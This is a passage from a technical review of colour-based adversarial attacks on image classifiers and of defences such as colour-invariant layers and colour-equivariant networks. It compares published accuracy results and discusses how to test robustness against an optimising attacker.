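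An attacker who knows about W would instead move the red region from (200, 50, 50) to (175, 75, 50) and the green one from (50, 126, 50) to (75, 101, 50). This keeps every channel within the cap of 25 and halves W to about 0.76. If every edge in the picture weakened by the same factor, CIConv's normalisation would cancel the change. The attacker can avoid this by weakening some edges and strengthening others.

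Nothing in the layer hides the gradients needed to find such changes, since it consists only of weighted sums, divisions, squares and a logarithm.

### Tests under optimised attack

There seems to be no published test of CIConv, or of any of Geusebroek's invariants, against ReColorAdv or another optimised attack. The closest measurements are for classifiers that receive only edge maps, under attacks that change pixels separately. *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* (2025) illustrates a problem with edge maps: adversarial noise that is almost invisible in brain scans is easier to see in their edge maps.

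Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, ran adaptive white-box attacks through both the edge detector and the classifier. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 25/255. The results depended heavily on the detector:

| Edge detector | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
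|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.2% | 0.2% |
| Canny, a standard method | 88.3% | 40.0% |
| Canny with an extra threshold | 87.0% | 76.8% |

The extra threshold sets weak changes in brightness to zero before the detector looks for edges, so the attacker has to make a fairly large change to add or remove an edge. The classifier with this threshold did slightly better than an adversarially trained network, which kept 72.6%.

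The advantage was smaller on colour photographs of faces (82.8% against 81.3%) and disappeared on photographs of more varied objects. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the thresholded detector was 67.9% accurate on clean images and 36.3% accurate under attack, compared with 76.5% and 44.2% for adversarial training.

CIConv has no such threshold, and its logarithm gives faint edges more weight. Without adversarial training, CIConv would probably do much worse than the thresholded detector under an optimised pixel attack. It might keep somewhat more accuracy against ReColorAdv, which gives the attacker less freedom within the same cap because pixels that share a colour must still match after the attack. The hue-shift results don't show how much more, because a fixed shift doesn't target the edges that the classifier relies on.

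## Colour-equivariant convolutional networks

Grayscale conversion and colour-invariant features discard some or all of an object's colour before the network can use it. Colour-equivariant networks keep the colour but share what they learn about shape across colours.

If a training set has many red cars and few blue ones, an ordinary convolutional network may learn a good filter for the edge of a red door but not for the edge of a blue one. A colour-equivariant network applies each filter in several colours with the same underlying weights, so the red cars also train the filters that respond to blue cars.

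The best-known design is the colour-equivariant convolution (CEConv), from the 2023 paper in which Lengyel and colleagues also tested CIConv under hue shifts. CEConv adapts group convolution, first used for rotated and mirrored images, to hue shifts.

### Rotated copies of each filter

A colour (R, G, B) is a point in three-dimensional space, and the grays lie on the straight line from black to white. Rotating every colour about this line changes the hues and leaves the grays in place. CEConv uses n equally spaced rotations, usually three. Rotation number k, written H(k), turns (R, G, B) into

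R′ = (c + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B

G′ = (a + b)R + (c + a)G + (a − b)B

B′ = (a − b)R + (a + b)G + (c + a)B

where c = cos(360°·k/n), a = (1 − c)/3 and b = sin(360°·k/n)/√3. The nine coefficients form the rotation matrix. With n = 3 and k = 1, c is −1/2 and both a and b are 1/2, so the formulas reduce to R′ = B, G′ = R and B′ = G. A rotation by 120 degrees just swaps the channels, and the brick red (200, 50, 50) becomes the green (50, 200, 50).

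A filter in the first layer has three weights, one per channel, for each pixel it covers. CEConv's first layer, the lifting layer, rotates these weights to make n copies of every filter and applies all of them to the picture. For example, a filter that covers a single pixel and has weights (1, −1, 0) responds to pixels with more red than green. Its rotated copies are (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). The three responses to the brick red are 150, 0 and −150. The responses to the green are −150, 150 and 0, the same numbers shifted by one place.

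The same thing happens for any filter. If f(y) is the colour of the picture at pixel y and ψ is the filter, the response of copy k at position x is

z(x, k) = Σ f(y) · H(k)ψ(y − x), summed over the pixels y

The dot multiplies matching channels and adds up the results. Rotating two colours together leaves their dot product unchanged, so rotating the picture by m steps has the same effect as rotating the filter by m steps in the opposite direction:

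Σ H(m)f(y) · H(k)ψ(y − x) = Σ f(y) · H(k − m)ψ(y − x) = z(x, k − m)

A hue shift of m steps therefore moves the responses m places round the circle and changes nothing else, which is the definition of equivariance.

In later layers, each feature has n values at every position, one for each hue shift. A filter there has a weight for each of these values, and copy k of the filter uses the same weights moved round by k places:

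z′(x, k) = Σ Σ z(y, r) · w(y − x, r − k), summed over the pixels y and the hue shifts r

Moving the inputs round the circle then moves the outputs by the same amount. Such a filter can also respond to combinations of colours. If one copy detects a red centre in a green surround, the others detect a green centre in a blue surround and a blue centre in a red surround.

At the end, group pooling takes the largest of each feature's n values. In the one-pixel example the maximum is 150 for both colours, so the shift doesn't change the output. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the pooling and gave the final layer all the copies separately, the network was as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one.

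Ordinary networks usually subtract a different average from each colour channel of the input. This would break the symmetry, so CEConv subtracts the same average from all three channels.

Singh and colleagues cut an ordinary network's accuracy on flowers to under 10% by swapping colour channels. Their swap rotates hue by 240 degrees, so a CEConv network with three rotations and pooling would be guaranteed to give every swapped picture the same label as the original.

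### Colours that pooling confuses

Pooling has a drawback, because the network must then give the same label to a close-up showing only a red pepper and to a copy with every hue shifted by 120 degrees, in which the pepper is green.

Most photographs contain more than one hue, which helps the network tell apart objects that differ in colour. Shifting the hues in a picture of a red flower among green leaves by 120 degrees gives a green flower among blue leaves. A real green flower has green leaves, so the network can still distinguish it from the red flower by comparing the hues of flower and leaves.

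The network also confuses only hues that are exactly 120 or 240 degrees apart. Gray-world correction turned the lemon and lime close-ups into two shades of gray, but their original hues are about 53 and 90 degrees, so a CEConv network can in principle tell them apart.

### Rotations that leave the colour range

Unless the number of rotations is one or three, some colours end up outside the range a picture can store. Rotating pure red, (1, 0, 0), by 60 degrees gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). A picture cannot store a negative blue value, so the program has to clip it to zero. Rotating the clipped colour, (2/3, 2/3, 0), back by 60 degrees gives (8/9, 2/9, 2/9), a paler red than the original.

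The two papers on this problem give different causes for it. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the first of CEConv's successors, say the rotated filters contain invalid colours that CEConv has to move back into range. Lengyel and colleagues trace the problem to the test pictures, which seems right, because a filter's weights may be negative and need no clipping. The mismatch arises because software clips the shifted pictures but the filters are not adjusted for the clipping. When Lengyel and colleagues let pixel values leave the normal range, their networks did equally well at every hue shift built into them. With clipping, the networks did better at some of these shifts than at others.

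Rotation about the gray line also differs from a hue shift in HSV, where a shift of 60 degrees turns pure red into bright yellow, (1, 1, 0). The two agree at multiples of 120 degrees but generally not at angles in between. An attacker who shifts hue in HSV, as Hosseini and Poovendran did, therefore makes a slightly different change from the one CEConv models.

### Shifting the picture instead of the filters

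Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by using a lifting layer that makes several hue-shifted copies of the image and leaves the filters unchanged. Later layers share weights around the hue circle, as in CEConv. The method uses HSL, a colour space related to HSV whose third number, luminance, is halfway between the largest and smallest RGB values. HSL luminance differs from luma, so the brick red and the green have the same luminance, 125, but different luma. Shifting pure red by 60 degrees in HSL gives yellow, and shifting it back gives pure red again.

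They measured the difference by shifting a picture's hue and then reversing the shift. With CEConv's rotation, the restored picture was off by more than 7% for every number of hue shifts except one and three, while the error with their own rotation was negligible.

The effect on classification was much smaller. Networks were trained to name the shape in computer-generated scenes whose objects, floors and walls had hues from one half of the colour range, then tested on scenes with hues from the other half. An ordinary network misclassified 51.25% of the test scenes. CEConv with four hue shifts, which suffers from clipping, misclassified 0.60%, and the new network with four shifts misclassified none. When only the object had a new hue, the error rates were 26.66%, 0.53% and zero. These scenes are very simple, so near-perfect scores on them are weak evidence of how the networks would perform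 on photographs.

On unaltered photographs, the four-shift network lowered the error rate from 25.4% to 20.4% on Stanford Cars and from 31.5% to 27.4% on Oxford Pets, but raised it from 32.0% to 34.7% on CIFAR-100. The gain on cars makes sense, since colour is mostly irrelevant to identifying them. On ImageNet, the ordinary network, CEConv and a three-shift version of the new network were within half a percentage point of each other, but each was trained only once.

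The choice of colour space affects how well these networks withstand hue shifts. In *Beyond RGB*, an independent reproduction of CEConv, Abbring, van den Bos and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam also built a version in LAB, a luma-chroma space similar to CIELUV. This network was as accurate after hue shifts of 120 degrees in LAB as on the original pictures. Shifts made in RGB or HSV, which produce slightly different colours, removed nearly all of this benefit.

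### Putting saturation and luminance on a circle

Hue is circular, but saturation and luminance range from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues extended their network to both by shifting them up and down and clipping values that fall outside this range. A saturation of 0.8 raised by 0.5 then becomes 1, and lowering it by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of the original 0.8. In later layers, moving the copies along by one place drops the last copy and leaves a gap, which the network fills with zeros.

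Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, map the bounded ranges of saturation and luminance onto circles to remove their endpoints. Saturation rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of its circle and falls back to 0 over the second. Hue, saturation and luminance each have a circle, so the colours lie on a three-dimensional torus, which gives the network its name.

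Suppose the saturation rises and falls at a steady rate, so that a change of 0.5 is a quarter-turn. A saturation of 0.8 sits at 144 degrees. A quarter-turn forward leads to 234 degrees, where the saturation is 0.7 on its way down, and a quarter-turn back returns it to 0.8. (The paper's own formulas use a sine curve instead of a steady rise and fall.)

The equivariance error is the difference between a network's features for a colour-shifted picture and the features that perfect equivariance would predict, divided by their sum. For saturation shifts, this error averaged 0.445 in the older network and 0.00000466, or about 5 in a million, in the new one.

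However, a finished photograph does not record which half of the circle a pixel is on. The network places a pixel with a saturation of 0.7 at 126 degrees, on the half where saturation rises, even if it should be at 234 degrees. Photo-editing software also clips saturation at the end of the scale instead of folding it back. For example, raising 0.8 by 0.5 gives 1, and none of the network's stored shifts undoes that change.

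Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state this limit for luminance in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*. Their network is exactly invariant only to a fixed set of luminance shifts applied to the whole picture, and only if every pixel stays in range. The word "perfect" in the hypertoroidal paper's title therefore needs the same qualification.

### Offset equivariant networks

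Cotogni and Cusano (2022), in *Offset equivariant networks and their applications*, built a network to handle changes in the colour of the light rather than hue shifts. It takes the logarithm of each pixel value, so a change of light in the von Kries model adds a separate constant to the whole of each red, green and blue channel.

The network keeps its features in three groups, one for each colour channel. Adding a constant to an input channel adds the same constant to every feature in that channel's group, at every layer. For example, if the red input rises by 0.3 everywhere, every feature in the red group rises by 0.3. This requires the weights into each feature to add up to 1 over its own group and to 0 over each of the other groups.

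At the end, the network averages each class's three scores, one from each group. New lighting raises the average for every class by the same amount. If the average scores for "cat" and "dog" were 2.0 and 1.5, they might become 2.4 and 1.9. The difference between them stays the same, so the predicted probabilities don't change.

This guarantee covers every strength and colour of the light, not just a fixed set of shifts, and requires no estimate of the light. It fails when pixel values clip or the light removes a channel completely. It also does not cover the hue shifts that CEConv handles, which gray-world correction cannot cancel either.

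The test used coloured light of random hue, not an optimised attack, and the saturation set how strong the cast was. The table gives error rates. "Corrected" means that a neural colour-balancing method processed the pictures first, and "colour jitter" means that the network trained on pictures with randomly changed colours.

| Network | No cast | Saturation 0.5 | Saturation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
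| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.67% | 12.6% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrected | 9.19% | 9.43% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, colour jitter | 9.20% | 9.91% | 11.9% |
| CIFAR-10, offset equivariant | 8.88% | 8.85% | 9.29% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.59% | 26.09% | 31.17% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 24.95% | 25.32% | 26.53% |
| ImageNet, offset equivariant | 24.85% | 24.92% | 25.71% |

The offset equivariant network loses almost no clean accuracy, and strong colour casts hardly affect it. Colour correction does nearly as well on ImageNet, although the correcting network adds about 54 million parameters. Colour jitter did badly on ImageNet, but Cotogni and Cusano had tuned it only for CIFAR-10. Their simulated lights could only darken a channel, so no pixel value exceeded the maximum. An attacker who brightened a channel would cause clipping and probably do more damage.

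### Coloured digits

Lengyel and colleagues tested when colour equivariance helps by colouring the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard dataset, red, green or blue on a gray background. The networks had to classify each picture by both digit and colour, which makes 30 classes. The training set had only 1,514 pictures, divided very unevenly among the classes, so a digit might be common in one colour and rare in another. The test set had 250 pictures of each class, with no colour shift and no attack.

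| Network | Average accuracy over ten runs |
|---|---|
| Colour-equivariant, without pooling | 91.4% |
| Ordinary | 71.6% |
| Colour-equivariant, with pooling | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, on grayscale pictures | 24.2% |

The equivariant network gained most on the rare classes, as expected if it applies what it learns about a digit's shape in one colour to other colours. The network with pooling did about as well as it could, since a network that recognised every digit but guessed the colour would score 33.3%.

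The version that scores 91.4% has no pooling, so a hue shift can change its answer. Pooling makes the network resist the shift, as a defence must, but then it cannot do the task. No network could both resist hue shifts and do this task, because turning a red 7 green changes its correct label.

In a second test, the networks had to name only the digit. Each digit had a usual hue, and the researchers varied how much the hue of individual pictures differed from it. The equivariant network without pooling beat the ordinary one at every setting. Once the standard deviation of the hue reached 48 degrees, colour carried little useful information and the version with pooling did best.

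Abbring and colleagues repeated the 30-class test and measured accuracies of 85.2% for the equivariant network and 66.8% for the ordinary one. Their training pictures differed somewhat, which may explain why both figures were lower than in the original test, but the gap was almost the same. They also widened the ordinary network until it took about as long to train as the equivariant one. This raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points, so extra computation does not explain the equivariant network's advantage.

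### Flowers and ImageNet under fixed hue shifts

For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues compared ordinary ResNets with CEConv networks that had three hue shifts and about the same number of parameters. "Shifted" accuracy is again averaged over fixed hue shifts, not measured under attack. The hybrid uses CEConv in the first two of the network's four stages, then pools over hue and continues with ordinary layers.

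| Network | Flowers-102, clean | Flowers-102, shifted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| CEConv | 68.2% | 33.3% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Hybrid | 68.4% | 33.3% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| CEConv, colour jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Hybrid, colour jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

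Without colour jitter, CEConv more than doubles average accuracy on shifted flowers, but 33.3% is still low. Accuracy at shifts of 120 and 240 degrees is as high as on clean pictures, but it drops quickly in between. Abbring and colleagues found the same peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

Colour jitter alone did far better. The ordinary network trained with jitter scored 68.4% on shifted flowers, and it beat both the full and the hybrid CEConv networks trained without jitter on the shifted versions of all eight datasets in the study. A defender against hue shifts should therefore add jitter before considering a new architecture.

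Robustness to colour shifts depends on the kind of augmentation. AugMix, a general-purpose method that mixes several distortions, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on flowers to 75.5% for clean images but only to 16.0% for shifted ones.

CEConv and jitter work well together. With three built-in shifts, no hue is more than 60 degrees from one the network already handles, so jitter only has to cover the hues in between. In a separate test on flowers, random shifts of up to 72 degrees in either direction were enough to make CEConv about equally accurate at every hue. Abbring and colleagues found that shifts of up to 144 degrees were not enough for an ordinary network.

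When the hybrid and the ordinary network are both trained with jitter, the hybrid's advantage is small except on flowers. It scores 0.3 to 3 points higher on the shifted versions of six of the eight datasets, and slightly lower on cars and Caltech-101. CIConv with jitter reached 75.7% on shifted flowers, higher than any of these networks.

The hybrid is clearly the better choice on ImageNet. Lengyel and colleagues suggest that its later layers can learn features for particular colours. But these layers receive features already pooled over hue, so their output is the same for a picture and a copy whose hue is shifted by 120 degrees. A simpler explanation is that the hybrid is wider than the full CEConv network. To keep the number of parameters equal, the full CEConv network has 55 channels in its first stage, while the hybrid has 63 and the ordinary network 64.

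CEConv helps on the Flowers dataset even in late network stages, but not on datasets where networks rely less on colour. Abbring and colleagues repeated part of this comparison and suspect that CEConv helps significantly only on colour-dependent datasets and only when combined with jitter.

### Tissue slides from different hospitals

The best real-world result for the newer networks comes from Camelyon17, a collection of stained lymph-node slides from five hospitals. The slides vary in colour because hospitals stain and scan them differently. The networks trained on slides from three hospitals and classified slides from a fourth. The images were unaltered, so the test involved no artificial colour shift or attack.

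| Network | Error rate, with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 28.9% ± 7.6 |
| CEConv | 28.8% ± 9.9 |
| Yang and colleagues, hue | 27.5% ± 3.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, saturation | 16.1% ± 2.7 |
| Hypertoroidal, saturation | 12.1% ± 2.2 |
| Hypertoroidal, luminance | 21.9% ± 2.3 |
| Hypertoroidal, all three | 20.0% ± 1.3 |

The slides differ mainly in saturation, and equivariance to saturation halves the error while equivariance to hue barely helps. Covering all three quantities is worse than covering saturation alone, probably because the extra copies leave the network room for fewer different features. The defence therefore works best when the defender knows in advance which kind of change to expect, which is a reasonable assumption for hospital scanners but much less so for an attacker.

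Abbring and colleagues had less success with saturation. Their networks shifted it in steps of 0.5 and clipped the results. Accuracy still peaked at the original saturation on both flowers and Camelyon17, which they attribute to the clipping. Yang and colleagues considered steps as small as 0.05 and took the range of saturation in the slides into account, so their shifts probably clipped fewer pixels.

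### Darkened and faded photographs

Yang, Xu and colleagues also tested networks on six sets of photographs after lowering the luminance of every picture by a fixed 0.5, half the full range. The table gives error rates for the ordinary network, the 2025 network with three luminance shifts and the hypertoroidal network with four.

| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, darkened | 2025 network, darkened | Hypertoroidal, clean | Hypertoroidal, darkened |
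|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 32.7% | 73.9% | 49.6% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.9% | 36.8% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 69.4% | 51.3% | 34.7% | 52.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 25.4% | 83.7% | 66.5% | 20.3% | 81.4% |
| Oxford Pets | 31.5% | 80.6% | 64.0% | 41.3% | 66.4% |
| STL-10 | 18.6% | 56.9% | 40.1% | 22.8% | 38.0% |

Both luminance networks do better than the ordinary one, but they still misclassify about half or more of the pictures on four of the six datasets. On cars, the hypertoroidal network's error rate rises from 20.3% to 81.4%, although a shift of 0.5 should match one of its four built-in steps. This is most likely because darkening by this much turns every pixel in the lower half of the scale black. Pixels with luminances of 0.2 and 0.4, for example, both become 0, and no network can recover the difference.

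The more exact construction also brings no clear gain for luminance. The 2025 network has the lower error on four of the six datasets, but only the difference on cars is large. It has lower error than an ordinary network trained with colour jitter on all six, so there is some evidence that architecture can reduce error more than jitter does for luminance, unlike for hue.

Lowering saturation by 0.5 did less damage. The hypertoroidal network for saturation reduced the error from 56.3% to 42.2% on Caltech-101 and from 30.3% to 21.0% on STL-10, but raised it from 37.3% to 42.9% on cars. The paper says its networks consistently beat the baselines on these tests. This overstates the results, because AugMix had a lower error on Caltech-101 (35.5%) than any hypertoroidal version. On the other datasets, the best version varies, and a defender would not know beforehand which to pick.

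The comparison on Small NORB, a set of gray pictures of toys under different lighting, also depends on which paper's figures are used. Yang and colleagues trained a network on medium light and report error rates of 18.5% in dim light and 25.1% in bright light. The hypertoroidal paper lists the same kind of network at 34.8% and 36.4%, and its own version with three luminance shifts at 14.4% and 31.5%. Compared with Yang and colleagues' figures, the newer design is better in dim light but worse in bright light.

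Results are better under milder darkening. Yang, Wu and colleagues put a luminance-equivariant network with eight shifts into a program that controls a robot arm from camera images. In simulation, lowering the luminance by 0.25 with clipping cut the ordinary program's success rate from 87.3% to 44.3%, but the equivariant program's only from 88.1% to 78.8%. In simulated scenes where the light varied in strength, direction and colour across the image, which the guarantee does not cover, the ordinary program succeeded 40.9% of the time and the equivariant one 70.2%.

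This network did better under varied lighting than an ordinary one trained on luminance-shifted pictures, succeeding 71.7% of the time against 57.1%, though the comparison covered only one group of tasks. On a real robot under dimmer light from the side, the equivariant program had an average success rate of 73% over three tasks, compared with 23% for the ordinary one, with ten trials per task. None of these lighting changes were chosen to make the program fail.

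### Computing cost

Every hue shift adds another copy of each feature. With three shifts, a CEConv version of ResNet-18 has about as many parameters as the ordinary network but needs 10.3 billion multiplications and additions per picture, compared with 3.6 billion. The two-stage hybrid needs 7.4 billion. Abbring and colleagues found that testing took about 2.3 times as long as with the ordinary network.

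A network that covers hue, saturation and luminance needs a copy for each combination of shifts, so four shifts of each require 64 copies. In tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues, the memory needed to train a ResNet-18 grew from about 1 gigabyte to 2.7 gigabytes with four hue shifts and 32 gigabytes with all 64 combinations. Training speed fell from 19.4 steps per second to 11.3 and 1.6, respectively.

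Using more shifts of a single quantity, such as hue, leaves smaller gaps between them but either requires more computation or reduces the network's capacity. Abbring and colleagues kept the network's width fixed on flower images, and its highest accuracy rose from 70.3% with one hue to 72.4% with five and 74.6% with ten. Yang, Xu and colleagues instead kept the number of parameters fixed on coloured digits. The error was lowest, at 1.96%, with four hues and rose to 9.19% with twenty, by which point the last layer had shrunk from 20 channels to 6.

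## What built-in symmetry guarantees against an optimising attacker

A colour-equivariant network with group pooling gives the same answer for a picture and every copy that its built-in colour shifts can produce. Together, these pictures are called the orbit of the original. With three hue rotations, the orbit of a photograph of a red car consists of the photograph and two copies, one with every hue rotated by 120 degrees and the other by 240.

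Let G be the set of built-in shifts and F the whole network, pooling included. Exact invariance means

F(g·x) = F(x) for every shift g in G

F makes the same prediction for every member of an orbit, so an attacker who can only swap x for another member of its orbit cannot change the prediction, even with full knowledge of the weights and unlimited computing power. Robust accuracy against this attacker therefore equals clean accuracy and can be measured without running an attack.

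Equivariance without pooling does not provide this guarantee. The one-pixel filter's three copies respond to brick red with 150, 0 and −150, and to the green 120 degrees away with −150, 150 and 0. The hue shift moves the numbers along by one place, as the equations predict. If the last layer uses the first number as its score for "red pepper" and the second as its score for "green pepper", the label changes. This explains the hue sensitivity of the unpooled network that Lengyel and colleagues tested. With pooling, the last layer receives the same input for both pictures, so it gives them the same label.

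### Small changes and the orbit

The three members of the orbit are usually far apart. Turning (200, 50, 50) into (50, 200, 50) changes two channels by 150 levels each, six times the cap in the RGB version of ReColorAdv. ReColorAdv cannot turn a picture into another member of its orbit unless the picture is nearly gray, so the guarantee covers almost none of the images the attack can produce.

In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) split each small change to an equivariant network's input into a part along the orbit and a part at right angles to it. Symmetry limits how much the network's gradients can vary along the orbit, but they write in their proof that it "offers no constraint" off the orbit. When the set of transformations is finite, the orbit is a few isolated points, so every small change moves off it. This applies both to three hue rotations and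 to the four 90-degree image rotations in their networks.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, the gradient has the same size at every member of the orbit. This makes the network equally sensitive at each built-in hue but does not reduce that sensitivity. If adding a faint pattern d to the picture of the red car fools the network, adding the hue-shifted pattern to the picture of the green car must fool it too, because the two altered pictures belong to one orbit (leaving aside clipping). For a 120-degree shift, the new pattern is d with its channels swapped, so it is no larger. An attacker who finds one successful change can therefore derive two more by shifting its hue.

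### Hues between the built-in ones

The simplest way to leave the orbit is to rotate the whole picture's colours by some other angle. Rotating the brick red by 30 degrees about the gray line gives roughly (187, 100, 13). The three copies of the filter now respond with 87, 87 and −173, and the pooled value drops from 150 to 87. Over the full circle it varies between 87 and 173, and it is exactly 150 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Lengyel and colleagues' accuracy curve for flowers peaks at the same angles.

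With ten rotations instead of three, the attacker can get at most 18 degrees away from the nearest built-in rotation. But the attacker can choose any angle, so a finite set never covers them all.

### Two meanings of a hue shift

A hue shift in HSV generally differs from the rotation about the gray line that CEConv uses, so an attacker who shifts hue in HSV can produce an image outside the orbit, even at an angle built into the network.

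Suppose a network has six hue rotations, 60 degrees apart, and a one-pixel filter that reads only the red channel. Rotating brick red, (200, 50, 50), by 60 degrees gives (150, 150, 0), and the largest response among the six copies of the filter stays at 200. Shifting the hue by 60 degrees in HSV gives a brighter yellow, (200, 200, 50), and the largest response rises to 250. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the HSV shift, although both changes are "hue shifts of 60 degrees".

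Yang and colleagues' networks shift hue in HSL, which produces the same colours as a hue shift in HSV. They handle the second change exactly, but not the first. In either case the orbit belongs to one colour space, and an attacker can use another. The 2018 attack also shifts saturation, which puts it outside the orbit of any network that covers only hue.

### Different shifts for different colours

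ReColorAdv can shift different hues in different directions. Suppose an image shows a red flower, RGB (200, 50, 50), among green leaves, RGB (50, 126, 50). Raising the flower's green channel by 25 moves its hue 10 degrees towards yellow. Raising the leaves' red channel by 25 moves their hue about 20 degrees towards yellow, in the opposite direction on the colour circle. No single hue shift does both, so even a network with a thousand built-in hue rotations would have no guarantee against this change.

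An attacker can also shift the hue of only part of a picture. Lengyel and colleagues regard their network as locally equivariant, because each filter responds to the colours in its own field of view. If one object turns from red to green, the features that see only that object move round by one place and the rest don't change. They consider this better than shifting the hue of the whole input, since it should help the network recognise several objects in any combination of hues.

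The property fails when the shift varies within the area a filter covers. Suppose a filter covers two neighbouring pixels, with weights (1, −1, 0) on each. Its pooled response is 300 if both pixels are brick red, and still 300 if both turn green. If only one turns green, the filter's three copies respond with 0, 150 and −150, and the pooled response halves. Filters in later layers cover more of the picture, so some eventually span the boundary between the shifted and unshifted parts. Attacks such as cAdv and ColorFool make changes of this kind. Aydin and colleagues describe cAdv as recolouring clusters of similar colours and ColorFool as recolouring regions found by segmentation.

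A network can classify recoloured pictures accurately even without a guarantee. In Yang and colleagues' computer-generated scenes, the three-shift versions of both CEConv and their own network misclassified at most 0.05% of pictures in which only the object had a new hue. However, those hues were chosen at random from five colours, not by searching for the one most likely to cause an error.

### The average hue and the worst hue

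Lengyel and colleagues' "shifted" accuracy is an average over hue shifts from −180 to 180 degrees. It estimates how often the network is right if chance picks the hue. An attacker picks the hue separately for each picture, so robust accuracy counts a picture only if the network is right at every angle:

average accuracy = the mean, over all pictures, of the share of angles at which the label is correct

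robust accuracy = the share of pictures whose label is correct at all angles

Average accuracy across hue angles can be much higher than accuracy against an attacker who chooses the worst angle for each picture. Suppose a test has 100 pictures and ten angles, including zero, and the network misclassifies each picture at exactly one angle, with ten failures per angle. A plot of accuracy against hue would be flat at 90%, yet the attacker could make the network fail on all 100 pictures.

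Results on CIFAR-10 suggest a large gap between accuracy under fixed hue shifts and accuracy under an optimising attack. An ordinary ResNet averaged 85.3% over these shifts, but Hosseini and Poovendran's random search reduced VGG16's accuracy to 5.7%. When the search aimed for a specific wrong label, 35.4% of attempts succeeded, so on average a picture could be given more than three of the nine wrong labels.

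The same problem is clearer in networks trained with random colour changes, because their average accuracy is so high. Lengyel and colleagues' ordinary network with colour jitter scored 93.0% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and averaged 92.9% on shifted ones, and their two-stage hybrid scored 93.9% and 93.8%. Hosseini and Poovendran's network, also trained on randomly shifted pictures, lost about 21 points when the attacker could search for shifts that fooled it. The networks differ and the search covered saturation as well as hue, so this loss doesn't directly estimate the hybrid's, but it does make the hybrid's averages weak evidence of robustness.

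The worst case for a single global hue shift is easy to measure, because the attack has one parameter and a tester can try practically every value. A quarter-degree shift changes one channel of a fully saturated colour by about one level out of 255, and covering the full circle in steps of that size takes 1,440 copies of each picture. A pooled network with three rotations needs only 480 copies, because its labels repeat every 120 degrees. The test uses no gradients and is very unlikely to miss a successful attack.

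Lengyel and colleagues could have produced a rougher version with almost no extra work, since they had already run their networks on a range of hue shifts and only needed to count the images classified correctly at all of them. Their published averages still set an upper limit on robust accuracy. CEConv without jitter averaged 33.3% on flowers, so its robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose any hue must be lower, possibly much lower, because the average includes the three peaks.

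Exhaustive search becomes impractical as the number of attack parameters grows. A tester can still search a fairly fine grid over hue and saturation together, but ReColorAdv's colour table has thousands of entries. The tester then has to rely on gradients, which can fail to find a successful recolouring even when one exists.

### When the gradients fail

The formula for hue has several branches. If red is the largest channel, the hue in degrees is

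60 · (G − B) / (largest channel − smallest channel)

and different formulas apply when green or blue is the largest. Near gray the denominator is tiny. The colours (101, 100, 100) and (100, 101, 100) look identical, but their hues are 0 and 120 degrees. For exact gray the formula divides zero by zero. There is another jump at red, where the hue goes from just under 360 degrees back to 0 while the colour hardly changes.

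A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it is useless at a jump and misleading close to one. An attack that runs its gradients through this formula may fail to find a recolouring that fools the network. The tester then records high accuracy under attack, even though the network may be no harder to fool than any other.

Laidlaw and Feizi had this problem when they tried ReColorAdv in HSV, where they describe the derivative of the conversion from RGB as highly discontinuous. They replaced HSV with a smoother approximation that arranges the colours in a hexagonal pyramid instead of a cone. With 100 steps, the attack in this space cut an undefended network's accuracy from 92.3% to 2.1%, compared with 4.4% in CIELUV and 8.2% in RGB. The ranking means little because the caps in different colour spaces don't allow equally visible changes. But a tester who had given up on HSV because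 it was hard to differentiate would have missed the most damaging of these attacks.

The trap is a real risk for Yang and colleagues' design, whose first layer converts the picture to HSL. The hue shift itself is well behaved. For a colour with R ≥ G ≥ B, for example, shifting the hue by 60 degrees gives

(R − G + B, R, B)

which has simple gradients. Software that calculates the hue as an intermediate step divides by the difference between the largest and smallest channels and later multiplies by it again, which can break down for gray pixels. An attacker should therefore write the shift directly as a function of red, green and blue. CEConv avoids the issue by rotating its filters, so an attack in RGB needs no colour conversion.

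Max pooling causes a milder difficulty in both designs. The gradient passes only through the largest copy of each feature, so an attacker who lowers that copy cannot tell from the gradient that another is about to become the largest and keep the pooled value high. Starting the attack from several random points should help, as should replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

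A convincing test would combine attacks that fail for different reasons. The tester would first run a gradient attack through a smooth version of the conversion, then a random search over colour changes, which does not use gradients. The tester could also craft recoloured pictures against an ordinary network, or against a smoothed copy of the defended one, and check whether they also fool the defended network. A picture should count as correct only if the defended network classifies it correctly under every attack. If random search beats the gradient attack, the gradients are probably unreliable, because an attacker with more information should do at least as well.

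The number of attack steps also matters. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network against ReColorAdv combined with separate pixel changes. Against the same combination, its accuracy was 14.9% when the attack ran for 100 steps, as in training, but 5.2% when it ran for 300.

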